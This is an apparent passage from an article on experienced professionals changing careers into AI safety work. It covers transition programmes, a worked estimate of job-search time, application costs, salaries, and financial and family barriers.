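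Some programmes focus on experienced people. 80,000 Hours recommends Successif, High Impact Professionals and a four-day course from the Centre for Effective Altruism, but doesn't report how many of their participants found jobs. High Impact Professionals also keeps a directory of candidates. A commenter on *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* suggested that an employer could take 10 to 15 names from the directory, interview a handful and make an offer, instead of reading hundreds of applications. Consultants for Impact helps management consultants find jobs with more social benefit.

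Two Generator residents organised Lateral Workshop, a free three-day event in September 2026 that introduced experienced professionals to people in the field. Kairos is also planning workshops for mid-career people, and thinks short events are the best way to get someone who already knows about AI safety to start working in it. For people who want to keep their jobs, attending a three-day event is much less risky than doing a three-month residency.

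Before joining a programme, a candidate could ask how many people started it two years ago, how many of them now have a paid job in AI safety, and how many had at least ten years' experience. A programme that accepts only the strongest applicants may have a high placement rate because those applicants would have found jobs anyway.

### What the search costs

Suppose that each application takes four hours and has a 1% chance of leading to a job. On average, the total time needed is:

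hours per job = hours per application / chance of success = 4 / 0.01 = 400

At ten hours a week, the average search of 400 hours would take 40 weeks of evenings and weekends, but the time would vary a lot with luck. With a 1% chance of an offer per application, half of these candidates would have an offer after 69 applications, or 276 hours, but 37% would still have none after 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

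Four hours may be too low, since five people in the 2026 study said that applications took much longer than employers claimed. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records 22 hours for one application to the MATS research fellowship, including 13 hours on forms for particular research groups. A recruiter at an effective altruism organisation had spent more than 100 hours applying to 16 organisations before getting the job, despite having held four part-time jobs in the movement.

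However, 1% may be too pessimistic for a well-matched candidate. If a round has 20 serious contenders with equal chances, each has a 5% chance, and the average search falls to 80 hours. Meeting people can also shorten the search. Ten extra hours of conversations per vacancy would raise the time per application from 4 hours to 14, which saves time overall if the chance of success rises from 1% to above 3.5% (14 / 400).

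The calculation assumes that each application's outcome is independent of the others, which is often wrong. If employers keep rejecting someone because the applicant's answers show little knowledge of the field, the next 20 employers will probably do the same. After several early rejections, asking someone in the field to criticise an application makes more sense than sending out more.

Pay varies too much to say in general how much a candidate will lose. Kairos offers a base salary of $140,000 to $195,000 for its senior posts, and up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. This would be a raise for many charity managers and a large cut for some technology executives. Advisers at 80,000 Hours sometimes suggest treating the move as an "impact sabbatical", a few years at a lower salary before returning to the private sector. Anyone planning to return should first ask people in their old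 industry whether they would be welcome back.

The months before the first salary can be harder to afford. At least three people in the 2026 study had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. Three people got a transition grant or paid fellowship, but one person who had successfully changed careers found such grants hard to understand from the outside. Three others could pay for the change themselves but knew people who couldn't. If getting hired takes months of unpaid effort, people with savings or a working partner will have an advantage, even if they aren't the best managers.

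Parents and carers also have less time for the reading and conferences that employers look for. One reader who replied to Nick had small children and a demanding job, and saw little point in applying if organisations could hire recent graduates of elite universities. Ochotnicka pointed out that residencies in California rule out many people with a mortgage, a job or a family. Work trials that last several days can cause a smaller version of this problem, especially for candidates who need a visa. Remote jobs help some of these candidates. Kairos hires remotely, although its staff meet in person three times a year.

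Seven of the 18 professionals eventually felt unable to keep investing in the career change. One described "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Leaders of programmes meant to bring people into the field had advised some candidates to look elsewhere. Five people had started their own projects, such as consultancies and paid services, and three more were considering it. One interviewee worried that this would produce many small, disconnected efforts when promising existing ones needed help to grow.

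Candidates can limit their losses by deciding in advance how much to spend, for example 200 hours or six months' savings, and what would justify continuing. A paid contract or several final interviews would be good reasons to go on, but encouragement from people who have no job to offer would not.
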